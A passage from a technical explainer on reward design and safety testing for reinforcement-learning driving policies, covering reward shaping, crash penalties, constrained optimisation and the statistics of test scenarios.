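| Total for a drive with a crash | −3 | −1 |
| Average | −2.1 | −0.1 |

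At the higher speed, the average with shaping is −0.15, so slowing down is now the better choice. The car also learns this sooner. If it speeds up and the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.15, it receives a penalty of 0.05 at that same step. With the accident penalty alone, it would have to learn the difference by comparing crash rates over many drives.

The refund of 0.1 after a crash is necessary. Without it, the potential in the crash state would stay at −1, because an accident is now certain, and the total penalty for a crash would be 2 instead of 1. The same rule applies to a drive that reaches its time limit. A car that is tailgating at the last step, with a potential of −0.3, must get 0.3 back, or the drive will be penalized for an accident that never happened. If the time limit is part of the task, the state should include the time left, as it should for the exact accident reward.

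The potential can only use information in the state, and the γ in the formula must be the one the algorithm uses. With γ at 0.99, a car with a constant risk of 0.1 receives +0.001 at every step. These rewards exactly offset the loss from delaying the later reward that cancels the initial penalty, so they don't encourage the car to stay in danger. Leaving γ out of the formula while the algorithm still discounts brings back a step penalty of 0.001, a hundredth of the original. Over the 20 steps near the van, the discounted penalties total about 0.018.

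The potential may also change during training, as it does when it comes from a safety critic. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Devlin and Kudenko extended potential-based reward shaping to time-dependent potentials in 2012.

A poor proxy does less harm in a shaping potential than in a step penalty, because shaping doesn't change which policies are best. For example, TTC is infinite when a tailgating car matches the speed of the car ahead, so a potential based on TTC gives no early warning of the danger. The policy would still learn to avoid tailgating if it crashed often enough while doing it. But because shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, it also can't correct a flawed ordinary reward. If that reward contains only an accident penalty, a parked car still gets the best possible score.

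The benefit of shaping also depends on the algorithm. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2003 result that shaping is equivalent to starting the algorithm with the potential as its initial value estimates. Shaping therefore helps most early in training, before the algorithm has learned good values. In GRPO, each trajectory gets one total score and all trajectories in a group start from the same scene, so shaping adds the same constant to every score. Subtracting the group's average removes that constant, so shaping has no effect.

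### Shaping in a driving task

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues tested a method of this kind on two driving tasks in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021). In one, a car drives a lap of a walled track, and in the other, it must follow a lead vehicle safely, using laser distance measurements and noisy estimates of its own speed. They published a journal version in 2025 under the title *HPRS*, the method's abbreviation.

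The designer sorts the requirements into safety, target and comfort, in order of importance. Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1 in the current state, except that safety scores can only be 0 or 1. Each score is multiplied by the scores of every more important requirement, and the potential is the sum of the results. The car-following task has two safety requirements, one target and four comfort requirements. When the car is safe, with a target score of 0.5 and comfort scores of 0.8 each, the potential is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + (0.5 × 4 × 0.8), or 4.1. If it hits the car ahead, one safety score becomes 0 and the target and comfort scores are multiplied by 0, so the potential falls to 1.

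Berducci and colleagues trained with SAC for a million steps and compared several rewards. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the car was safe, and the share in which it also reached the target.

| Reward | Following: safe | Following: safe and complete | Lap: safe | Lap: safe and complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPRS | 100% | 99% | 97% | 73% |
| Hand-designed | 97% | 97% | 74% | 74% |
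| Sum with equal weights | 74% | 73% | 99% | 69% |
| Sum with higher weights for safety | 82% | 81% | 96% | 75% |
| One score computed from the whole episode so far | 94% | 12% | 38% | 32% |

HPRS clearly beat the weighted sums at following, but they were about equal on the lap. The score based on the whole episode did badly at both. At following, it mostly produced cars that were safe but didn't finish, as one might expect when an algorithm that learns values step by step receives its information late. Berducci and colleagues also ran the HPRS policies on small model race cars. This shows that the policies can work outside the simulator, but not how often they fail there.

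These results are not a clean test of potential-based shaping, because part of the success may come from rewarding the car for being in good states. Berducci and colleagues prove that HPRS preserves the best policy when there is no discounting, but they trained with γ at 0.99 and left γ out of the shaping formula. A car that keeps a potential of 4.1 therefore receives 0.041 more per step than it would under exact shaping. Over a long episode, the discounted total of this extra reward approaches 4.1, which is more than the reward of 1 for reaching the target. The formula also makes no exception for the last state, so a car that crashes loses potential and doesn't get it back. This loss acts as a collision penalty, which the ordinary reward in HPRS doesn't include.

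In another experiment, the car kept the minimum comfortable distance 85% of the time in the car-following task without the comfort requirements. With them, it did so only 55% of the time, although one of them required exactly that distance. The car gave up some distance to keep up, and the success rate for another comfort requirement, not falling too far behind, rose from 61% to 90%.

Evidence from other tasks is also limited. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* points out that reports of faster learning come mostly from grid worlds and other systems with few variables, and that most successes in robotics have used simpler, direct rewards.

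### Rewarding the route and ending it at a crash

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, took almost the opposite approach by removing most of the step-by-step guidance. Their reward is

r = RC · p₁ · p₂ · … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completed during the step. Each factor p is 1 in normal driving and lower during a minor violation, such as speeding. A collision, a red-light violation or leaving the road ends the episode, so the car cannot complete the rest of the route. T is an additional penalty of 1 for collisions and red-light violations, and 0 otherwise.

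The complete route is worth 100 points, so the car can't earn more by lingering in an easy spot. The factors multiply progress and are never negative, so driving is never worse than standing still, except for the risk of the small penalty T. The BTN reward of Jurj and colleagues similarly multiplies speed by 1 − BTN, but it becomes negative when BTN exceeds 1.

Jaeger and colleagues also avoid penalizing the same near miss anew at every step. If a constant-speed prediction leads to a collision within one second, the car earns half its normal progress reward for the next 500 steps. A near miss that lasts five steps therefore reduces the reward by almost the same amount as one that lasts a single step. Because the penalty depends on earlier steps, the value function receives its remaining time as an input.

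The experiment compared the new reward with that of Roach, an earlier driving policy. Roach's reward adds up terms for how closely the car matches the desired speed, position and direction computed by a set of rules. Both policies learned by PPO in the CARLA simulator, from a map-like view of the true positions of all road users. The test used 36 routes with dangerous situations. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five training runs for two batch sizes (the number of samples used in each update).

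| Reward | Score with batches of 256 | Score with batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of terms (Roach) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion (CaRL) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small batches, the detailed guidance helped, and Roach's reward scored 13 points higher. With large batches, Roach's reward produced cars that didn't drive at all on many routes. They received high rewards for position and direction while standing still, much like the PTTC car that gained distance by staying where it was. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that large batches remove random variation that helps training escape such a policy. With each reward at its better batch size, the scores are 38 and 34, too close to rank the rewards from five runs each, but the summed reward clearly failed with large batches.

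Even with small batches, some cars learned to exploit a loophole in the summed reward by waiting at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step of the red phase. In many training runs, the cars eventually stopped waiting at green lights but still slowed down as they approached them.

Large batches matter because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 300 million samples and the batch size to 16,384, which took a week on one machine with eight GPUs. The driving score rose from 31 to 64. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, and its vehicle collision rate was nearly seven times as high (2.42 against 0.36). Most of this difference is probably due to the amount of training, since Roach used only 10 million samples. A rule-based planner scored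 higher, at 73, but it had advance information about which dangerous situations would appear.

In this reward, a crash is penalised mostly through the progress that the car can no longer make. Jaeger and colleagues discount by 0.99 per step, with ten steps per second. On a one-kilometre route at 5 metres per second, a crash therefore loses at most 5 points of discounted future progress, plus 1 from T. The loss is smaller near the end of the route, where little progress remains.

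This caused a problem in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, where every drive lasts 15 seconds even if the car completes its route sooner. Jaeger and colleagues found that cars drove aggressively for short-term progress and did less to avoid collisions. The researchers solved this by adding a bonus for every step without a terminal infraction. The bonus made up 60% of the total reward. After 500 million samples, the policy scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other vehicles followed their recordings and 90.6 when they reacted. The best rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1, respectively.

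### When each approach works

A summed reward also succeeded in nuPlan. Jaeger and colleagues trained another policy with a reward that added terms for TTC, comfort and speed to route completion, in the same proportions as the benchmark's score. With twice as many samples, it reached 93.9 and 93.1, ahead of the rule-based planner. In early tests in CARLA, the same kind of reward made the policy worse, because the car again learned not to drive. A car can't easily get stuck this way in nuPlan, because it starts at the human driver's speed and a recorded vehicle may run into it if it stops.

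Summed terms are therefore less risky when the starting scenes force the car to drive and the weights match the metric engineers will use to judge it. A training scenario that starts the car from rest, like the one Jurj and colleagues used, does not force it to drive, so it lacks this protection. A designer can check for the problem before training by comparing the total reward for staying parked through a whole episode with the total for an ordinary safe drive.

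The route-completion reward needs large batches. It did worse than the summed reward with batches of 256 and better with batches of 1,024, although the amount of simulation was about the same. Jaeger and colleagues chose PPO because it learns from rewards summed over many steps. They warn that SAC, which relies more on step-by-step value estimates, may struggle more with so little guidance, but they didn't test this. Jurj and colleagues and Berducci and colleagues both used SAC, so their experiments don't show how a reward like CaRL's would have done in their tasks.

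Potential-based shaping suits a designer who already has a sound reward for accidents and progress but can't run enough simulation to learn from it directly. It is most useful with an algorithm that learns values step by step, and a rough proxy such as time headway may be good enough for the potential. With hundreds of millions of samples, the algorithm can learn the values itself, so shaping helps less. A designer could also add exact shaping to a route-completion reward without changing how it ranks policies, but Jaeger and colleagues did not try this.

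## Pricing accidents or limiting their probability

A car can nearly always avoid accidents by driving more slowly or not driving at all. A reward that counts both progress and accidents therefore determines how much progress the policy should give up to avoid an accident. The designer can set this tradeoff directly through the penalty for a crash, or can limit how often accidents may happen and let the algorithm find the penalty.

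### The break-even accident rate

Suppose a finished trip earns 100, a parked car earns 0, and a crash costs C. If a share q of trips ends in a crash, driving earns 100(1 − q) − Cq on average. This is better than parking as long as

q < 100 / (100 + C)

With a crash penalty C of 100, driving earns more reward than parking as long as fewer than half of trips end in a crash. With C at 10,000, the break-even crash rate is about 1%. C must be about 100 million for parking to become the better choice at one crash per million trips.

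The same penalty also determines how much extra crash risk is acceptable for a small gain in reward. With C at 10,000, driving more boldly to earn 5 more points per trip raises the average score only if it causes less than one extra crash in about 2,000 trips.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied this test to published rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, stopping conditions and step length, so they asked the other papers' researchers for the missing details. They could then estimate the undiscounted return for nine of the papers in three cases: a successful trip, a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked.

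Under seven of the nine rewards, crashing halfway earned more than staying parked. The table shows two of these seven, followed by the two that passed.

| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Town route in CARLA | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Turning at an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 |

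(For the crash in the crowd, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, but their formula gives about −2,342, which also fits their later results.)

Every tenth of a second, the roundabout car receives a reward equal to its speed in metres per second, and it loses 10 points for a crash. At 5 metres per second, it makes up that loss in about 0.2 seconds. The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, so 0.02 millimetres of progress offsets the damage.

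For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated the share p of trips that must succeed before driving is better than parking:

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

With the intersection reward, the break-even success rate is 0.83, so driving is better than not driving unless more than about one trip in six ends in a crash. With the crowd reward, the rate is 0.96, or about 25 successful trips per crash. Each of these trips is only 40 metres long, so driving breaks even at one crash per 1.02 kilometres.

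Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported collisions in the United States. They took the rate for drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the highest rate, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. None of the nine rewards requires a policy to crash less often than those drunk drivers. Even under the strictest, the crowd reward, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as they do would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

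The comparison is rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and route lengths, one of the nine tasks was a racing game, and people don't report every minor bump to the police. These problems are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

But a reward that fails the test can still produce a careful driver, because a successful trip earned the most under all nine rewards. The route-completion reward of Jaeger and colleagues also fails, since it gives 50 − 1 = 49 for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked. It still trained a fairly good policy. The flaw matters most when waiting is the only safe option. Abouelazm and colleagues give the example of an obstacle blocking the road.

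The PDM score passes the test because a plan that stands still scores 7/12, or about 0.58, and an at-fault collision with another road user scores 0. However, a plan that has such a collision up to about 42% of the time and otherwise scores 1 still has a higher average score than standing still.

The break-even rate also depends on settings that seem unrelated to safety. In the crowd task, a parked car loses 0.1 at every step until the 120-second time limit. Halving the limit would halve that loss and raise the break-even rate from about 1 to 3.2 kilometres per crash.

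### Checking the rest of the reward

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks, including the comparison of a crash with parking and the break-even calculation. Another check looks for reward shaping that may change which policy is best. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers, including eight of the ten they examined closely. None of those eight separated the shaping from the reward for the actual task.

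When a trained car does something undesirable, the designer can check the reward for a loophole by calculating the return of that drive and of the same drive with only the bad behaviour removed. If the drive with the bad behaviour has the higher return, the reward has a loophole.

The remaining checks look for warning signs. A reward may leave out an outcome that matters, such as the passengers' comfort, or count one twice, as when it penalises both collisions and repair costs. The description of the task may be incomplete, or the designers may have tuned the reward by trial and error. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their reward had adjusted it until the policy drove satisfactorily. A crash penalty chosen this way may suit only the algorithm and training length used for the tuning, and it is weak evidence of how much risk the designer considers acceptable.

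As an alternative, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 and a crash kills one person, driving breaks even at one such crash per 580,000 trips.

Most crashes are less serious, so the penalty should depend on severity, which AM does not take into account. Abouelazm and colleagues criticise fixed penalties because they are the same for a minor bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. The crowd reward multiplies its penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed in metres per second, so the penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second is 67 times the penalty at 1 metre per second.

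### What very large penalties do to learning

A penalty of 100 million gives the right break-even for one crash per million trips, but it makes learning almost impossible. If an early policy crashes in 1% of its trips, its scores have a standard deviation of about 10 million. The algorithm would then need roughly a trillion trips to detect that another policy earns 10 more points of progress. Even at one crash per million trips, it would need about 100 million trips.

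The car may also learn not to move. An untrained policy crashes often, so with a huge penalty, parking is better than any driving the car can do yet. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The break-even formula shows how fast the designer can raise the penalty, C. While the car crashes in 20% of its trips, driving is better than parking only if C is below 400. At a crash rate of 1%, the limit rises to 9,900.

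A much smaller penalty is enough if the car always has a completely safe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) analyzes how large the penalty must be for safe actions to have higher values than unsafe ones. Suppose the car earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and an unsafe action leads to a crash within 20 steps. In the worst case, the unsafe action earns 1 at every step until the crash and the safe action earns nothing. A one-time crash penalty of about 22 then makes the safe action better. If the crash can happen up to 60 steps later, the penalty must be about 83.

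In random traffic, every action may carry some risk, so the penalty again sets how accident risk is weighed against other rewards. *ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty at which the best policy minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. It considers only policies that eventually reach some end state, which excludes staying parked forever. But minimising that probability can still mean driving extremely slowly, and most designers would accept a small risk to avoid that.

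### Setting a limit and letting the algorithm find the price

With a limit, the designer chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of an accident per scenario, and the task becomes

maximise E[progress] subject to P(AM = 1) ≤ δ

The Lagrangian method turns this into a reward with an adjustable price λ for an accident:

L = E[progress] − λ · (P(AM = 1) − δ)

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), on motion planning for automated cars, calls this the most commonly used approach in constrained reinforcement learning. Training repeats three steps:

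1. The simulator runs a batch of scenarios with the current policy and measures the share that end in an accident.
2. The algorithm improves the policy using progress minus λ · AM as the score.
3. It changes the price to max(0, λ + η · (measured share − δ)), where η sets how fast the price moves.

With δ at 1% and η at 1,000, an accident rate of 4% raises λ by 30, and a rate of 0.4% lowers it by 6. In the second step, the simulator can apply λ as a penalty on the first collision, so the learning algorithm does not change. If the designer has made dangerous scenes more common in training, the measured accident rate needs importance weights, or λ will be updated using the wrong rate.

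Once λ has settled, it measures how much progress the policy would lose if the limit were tightened. At a λ of 5,000, lowering the accident rate by another 0.1 percentage points would reduce progress by about 5 points. If the policy stays below the limit without any penalty, λ falls to zero and training no longer rewards making the car safer. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum λ based on the harm an accident does.

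The limit may also be impossible to meet. AM counts accidents that other drivers cause, so even a parked car may exceed a very strict δ. The penalty per accident then rises without bound, and training has all the problems of a very large penalty. Counting only at-fault accidents makes parking a safe fallback.

Sometimes no price leads to the best permitted policy. Suppose the car can learn only three ways of driving:

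| Driving | Progress | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 75 | 0% |
| Medium | 80 | 1% |
| Fast | 100 | 2% |

Of the three policies, medium is the best one that meets a 1% limit. But it beats fast only if λ is above 2,000 and beats slow only if λ is below 500, so no λ makes it beat both. During training, λ fluctuates around 1,250, where slow and fast are equally good, and training switches between them. The accident rate may average exactly 1% over training, but the last policy saved may be the fast one, with a rate of 2%.

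The accident penalty, λ, can also make training unstable. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) compared its method with two Lagrangian ones on lane changes, overtaking and intersections. In the Lagrangian methods, λ grew quickly when the car violated the safety requirement, which enlarged the policy updates, and the value estimates swung widely. The paper's method trained more smoothly, but the comparison used only one random seed, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A designer using the Lagrangian method can reduce such swings by measuring the accident rate over more scenarios, changing λ slowly and capping it.

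### Why a limit on unsafe steps is different

Standard software for constrained reinforcement learning usually limits the expected sum of per-step costs. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps, which can be very different from the share of scenarios with a violation.

For example, suppose a step is unsafe if time to collision is below 1.5 seconds. Policy A has no unsafe steps in 99% of scenarios and 100 in each of the rest, while policy B has one in every scenario. Both average one unsafe step per scenario. A designer who cares about total exposure may be right to treat them equally, but one who wants at most 1% of scenarios to contain an unsafe step has to reject B.

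Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a limit on the probability of any violation a joint chance constraint. They give an inequality that connects it to the step count:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

Limiting the expected number to 0.01 therefore guarantees that at most 1% of scenarios contain a violation. But this can be far too strict. Policy A already meets the 1% limit, yet if each violation still lasted 100 steps, it would have to reduce its violations to one scenario in 10,000.

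Requiring that 99% of steps be safe is too lenient, because it permits six unsafe steps in every 600-step drive. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that safety averaged over steps is necessary but not sufficient for safety over the whole episode.

As with the first-collision reward, the simulator can assign a cost only at the first unsafe step and record the violation in the state. The expected cost then equals the share of scenarios with a violation. Wachi and colleagues write that joint chance constraints are hard to solve directly and that most researchers approximate them. In simulation, however, recording the violation in the state lets ordinary software handle these constraints.

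Discounting later crashes loosens the limit. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a limit of 1% would permit a crash rate of about 7.5% if every crash came after 200 steps.

### Limiting the probability directly

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, work with the probability that a whole episode stays safe. The gradient of this probability is the REINFORCE gradient using a score S as the return, where S is 1 if every step was safe and 0 otherwise. If only collisions count as unsafe, S is 1 − AM. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, generalize this to any bounded score of a whole trajectory, so a designer could also constrain the average closest distance.

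With this score, an episode with a single unsafe step contributes nothing to the gradient. Chen and colleagues therefore also developed an actor-critic version, which replaces S at each step with the estimated probability of staying safe from the next step on, or with 0 if a violation has already happened. The first 499 steps of an episode that fails at step 500 can then still contribute to the gradient. In their navigation task, they estimated this probability from the distance to the nearest obstacle. Traffic would require a safety critic that also accounts for speeds and other drivers.

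Chen and colleagues adjust λ after every episode. With a safety target of 95%, a safe episode lowers λ by 0.05η and an unsafe one raises it by 0.95η, so λ stays level on average when one episode in twenty is unsafe. They prove that the target is met on average over training if the policy is nearly optimal for the current λ at each update. In their experiments, they updated the policy only once per change in λ, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. Even if it did, the final policy could still miss the target, because the proof covers only the average.

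The method was tested on a simulated spacecraft that had to land without ever exceeding a set speed. The table gives the share of landings that met this requirement, averaged over ten training runs with 200 test landings each.

| Training | Safe landings |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Limit on the sum of step costs | 89.0% |
| Limit on the probability, REINFORCE version | 93.3% |
| Limit on the probability, actor-critic version | 95.3% |

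Only the actor-critic version reached the 95% target. In the navigation task, limiting the probability also gave better returns overall for the same level of safety. These tasks contain no traffic, and a target that allows failure in one episode out of twenty is far looser than any requirement a road vehicle would have to meet.

A limit on the probability can also encourage reckless driving after a first accident, because once AM is 1, further collisions by a car that continues after a bump don't change it. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) shows that a controller may even cause violations because they lower its cost. In one test environment, its safe trajectories had an average cost of 16.38 and its unsafe ones only 0.96. A modified method that optimises only the performance of safe trajectories raised the average for unsafe ones to 6.85 and left that for safe ones almost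 unchanged, at 16.23. These averages imply that about 40% of trajectories were unsafe under both methods, so the original controller's savings came almost entirely from its unsafe trajectories. In driving, ending the episode at the first accident and giving no credit for progress in that drive removes most of this incentive.

Mestres and colleagues avoid an oscillating penalty for accidents. At each update, their algorithm chooses the change closest to the one that would improve performance fastest, while keeping the estimated violation probability under control. If the first policy is safe, later ones should stay close to the limit throughout training. But this guarantee requires about 120,000 episodes per update to estimate the violation probability to within one percentage point with 99% probability, and a second condition requires more episodes as the number of adjustable values in the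 policy grows. They trained a humanoid robot and a small drone that flew between waypoints without collisions, but they acknowledge that these experiments didn't meet all the theory's assumptions.

### Limits in driving

Researchers have also trained driving policies with constraints, mostly on sums of step costs. *CRLLK* (2025) used two learned penalty weights to keep a vehicle in its lane, one for leaving the lane and one for collisions. Each collision step has a cost of 1, so the collision limit is equivalent to a limit on AM if the episode ends at the first collision. *CRLLK* reports longer distances, fewer lane deviations and better collision avoidance than traditional approaches, both in simulation and in the real world.

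*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes work with constrained policy optimisation, which restricts each policy update to keep the expected cost within its limit. One team ran several learners in parallel to collect enough safe experience for these updates.

A single limit for all scenarios doesn't control where accidents happen. If three quarters of the scenarios take place on a quiet motorway and one quarter near a school, a policy can meet an overall limit of 1% with no accidents on the motorway and accidents in 4% of the school scenarios. Separate limits for each type of scenario prevent this. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a finer version called Feasible Actor Critic, in which the price λ(s) depends on the current state.

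Limits on the collision probability itself are easier to find in planning than in learning. *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (2025) simulated three cars crossing an intersection, with the collision probability limited to 5%. Both planners it compared stayed below the limit in 100 simulations, and the more cautious one had no collisions.

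A limit near one accident per million scenarios would be much harder to train on. If the algorithm adjusts λ after every drive, a single crash raises λ as much as 999,999 safe drives lower it, so λ hardly responds to the policy's current behaviour. A designer can instead train to a limit that can be measured in a reasonable number of simulated drives, perhaps a 1% accident rate in deliberately dangerous scenes. What that limit means for ordinary traffic depends on how often those scenes occur on the road. If they make up one scenario in 10,000 and accidents happen nowhere else, a 1% accident rate in them is one accident per million scenarios overall.

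## Checking the trained policy against the scenario metric

A policy that scores well on a proxy, or stays within a limit during training, may still have more accidents than the policy it replaces, so the designer needs to test it separately. Testing is easier than training in one respect, because every scenario-level metric that applies to a drive has its final value once the drive is over.

### Running the test

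1. Before training, the designer sets aside scenarios for the test. If they come from recordings, all scenes from one drive should be on the same side of the split, because neighbouring scenes are nearly identical.
2. The simulator runs the finished policy in these scenarios, among traffic that reacts to it, for somewhat longer than a training episode.
3. The simulator stores everyone's positions and speeds. The designer then computes AM, closest distance, PET and any other metrics from this record.
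4. Reference policies drive the same scenarios. Useful ones are the previous policy, a simple rule-based driver and a parked car.
5. The designer reports the accident rate beside the distance covered or the share of trips completed.

The last step matters because the parked car has a nearly perfect accident rate but makes no progress. A single score that combines the two can still hide a weakness, so *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports two more numbers beside the overall nuPlan benchmark score. The success rate is the share of scenarios with a score above zero, which excludes those where the car has a serious collision, leaves the road, drives the wrong way or hardly moves. The all-core pass rate is the share of scenarios in which every core measure, such as safety, comfort and efficiency, is above 0.5.

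The choice of scenarios can also favour one policy. For example, nuPlan's Test14-hard set contains, for each of 14 scenario types, the 20 scenarios out of 100 in which the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored lowest. This puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, because the set may leave out the scenarios that are hardest for other planners. Similarly, if a designer tests a new policy only on scenarios where the old one crashed, the new policy will look safer even if it crashes just as often elsewhere.

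### How many scenarios are enough

If the true accident rate is p, the probability of driving n independent scenarios without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A policy with no accidents in 3,000 scenarios therefore has an accident rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A single accident would raise that bound to about 0.16%.

An accident rate of 0.1% is still high. If each scenario lasts one minute, it means an accident about every 17 hours of driving. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the car would have to complete 3 million scenarios without an accident. Road tests have the same problem, and de Gelder and colleagues estimate that statistical evidence of safety would require driving on the order of billions of kilometres.

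Comparing two policies takes more scenarios than bounding the rate of one. For a test with 5% significance (two-sided) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each policy needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With accident rates of 1% and 0.5%, this is about 4,700 scenarios per policy. With 0.1% and 0.05%, it is about 47,000.

Running both policies in the same scenarios can reduce the number of scenarios needed, because only those in which exactly one policy crashes help to distinguish them. In the best case, the safer policy crashes only where the other one does too, and about 1,600 scenarios are enough. We would expect only the worse policy to crash in about eight of them, and six such scenarios are enough for significance in this case.

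These numbers assume that the scenarios are independent. If a designer extracts 3,000 scenarios from 300 recorded drives, and those from the same drive tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to 300 and the bound is nearer 1%. Repeating a scenario doesn't help if the policy and the traffic are both deterministic. If the designer includes extra dangerous scenes in the test, estimating the accident rate also requires importance weights.

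A small group of scenarios gives only a rough estimate of a planner's failure rate. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) tests lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic, with ten scenarios at each density. A planner that succeeds in all ten could still have a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

Picking the policy that does best on the test set makes it look safer than it is. Suppose a designer saves 20 versions of a policy during training, each with a true accident rate of 0.1%, and tests each in 1,000 scenarios. Each version has a 37% chance of having no accidents, so at least one will almost certainly have none. The designer should choose the version on one set of scenarios and measure its accident rate on another.

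To show that one reward is better than another, the designer also needs several training runs with each. When Jaeger and colleagues trained Roach with its original settings, its driving score had a standard deviation of 14 points between training runs. With that much variation, a designer would need about 31 training runs per reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

### Common failures

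| Failure | Sign in the test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The car barely moves | Hardly any accidents and hardly any progress | A step penalty that never reaches zero, or a crash penalty too large for an untrained policy |
| It follows too closely at equal speed | TTC is infinite, but time headway is well below a second | A proxy that assumes the leader holds its speed, such as TTC, required deceleration or BTN |
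| It crashes late in the episode | Crashes cluster near the time limit, or just after it in longer test drives | Discounting, or too little future reward left to lose |
| It ends episodes early | Short drives that end in a crash or off the road earn more than complete ones | Negative step rewards that stop when the episode ends |
| Training reward rises, but the accident rate does not fall | Only the terms for speed, comfort or the proxy improve | Accidents count too little or are too rare, the proxy misses the danger, or the policy overfits |

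Some of these signs appear only in tests designed to reveal them. A car that follows too closely may never crash behind leaders that brake gently, so the test should include some leaders that brake at 8 m/s². The test drives should also be longer than the training episodes, because a policy may still be heading for a collision at the point where an episode would end.

The last failure in the table has several possible causes, and measuring the accident rate on the training scenarios too helps to tell them apart. If the rate has fallen there but not in the test, the policy has overfitted. If it has fallen in neither, the cause may be the reward or too few accidents in training. The test may also be too small to show an improvement, since with 500 scenarios, a fall from 1% to 0.5% means about 2.5 accidents instead of 5.

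### How well quicker tests agree with closed-loop driving

In a closed-loop test, the policy makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the situations it faces next. Closed-loop simulation is slow, so many researchers use open-loop tests, which score one plan at a time. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop and Bench2Drive as fully closed-loop.

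*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results of eight planners on both benchmarks. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the planners in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| PDM score | 0.90 |
| Progress (EP) | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road (DAC) | 0.71 |
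| TTC | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0.45 |

The older measure, distance from the human trajectory, had no significant correlation with the driving score in a separate set of seven planners. The PDM score is clearly a better guide. NAVSIM's collision term may still be informative about accidents despite its low value, because the driving score isn't an accident rate. Hitting a vehicle only multiplies the driving score by 0.6, so a car that completes its route after one such collision scores 60, more than the 50 for a car that stops halfway without hitting anything.

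The result also depends heavily on one planner, SafeDrive, which has the best NAVSIM values for collisions, TTC and staying on the road but ranks only fifth of eight on Bench2Drive. Without it, the correlation for collisions rises from 0.45 to about 0.67. Wang and colleagues attribute its low rank to cautious driving, which incurs penalties for slowness and running out of time. This explanation is doubtful, because they say the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores leaves slowness out of the driving score and relaxes the time limit. They also report that repeated runs of the same model differ by about 5 points, which is enough to change the order of some neighbouring planners.

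NAVSIM's second version, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to a closed-loop test. The planner first plans four seconds from a real recording. It then plans again from several artificial camera views, which the researchers rendered in advance from positions the car might have reached. Views near the end of the first plan count most. The method therefore tests, without a full simulation, whether a planner can recover from its own small errors.

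Across 83 planners, these scores explained 80% of the variance in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best single-stage test. The closed-loop drives lasted eight seconds, the same as the two stages together, so the comparison provides little evidence about errors that build up over minutes.

### The traffic in the test

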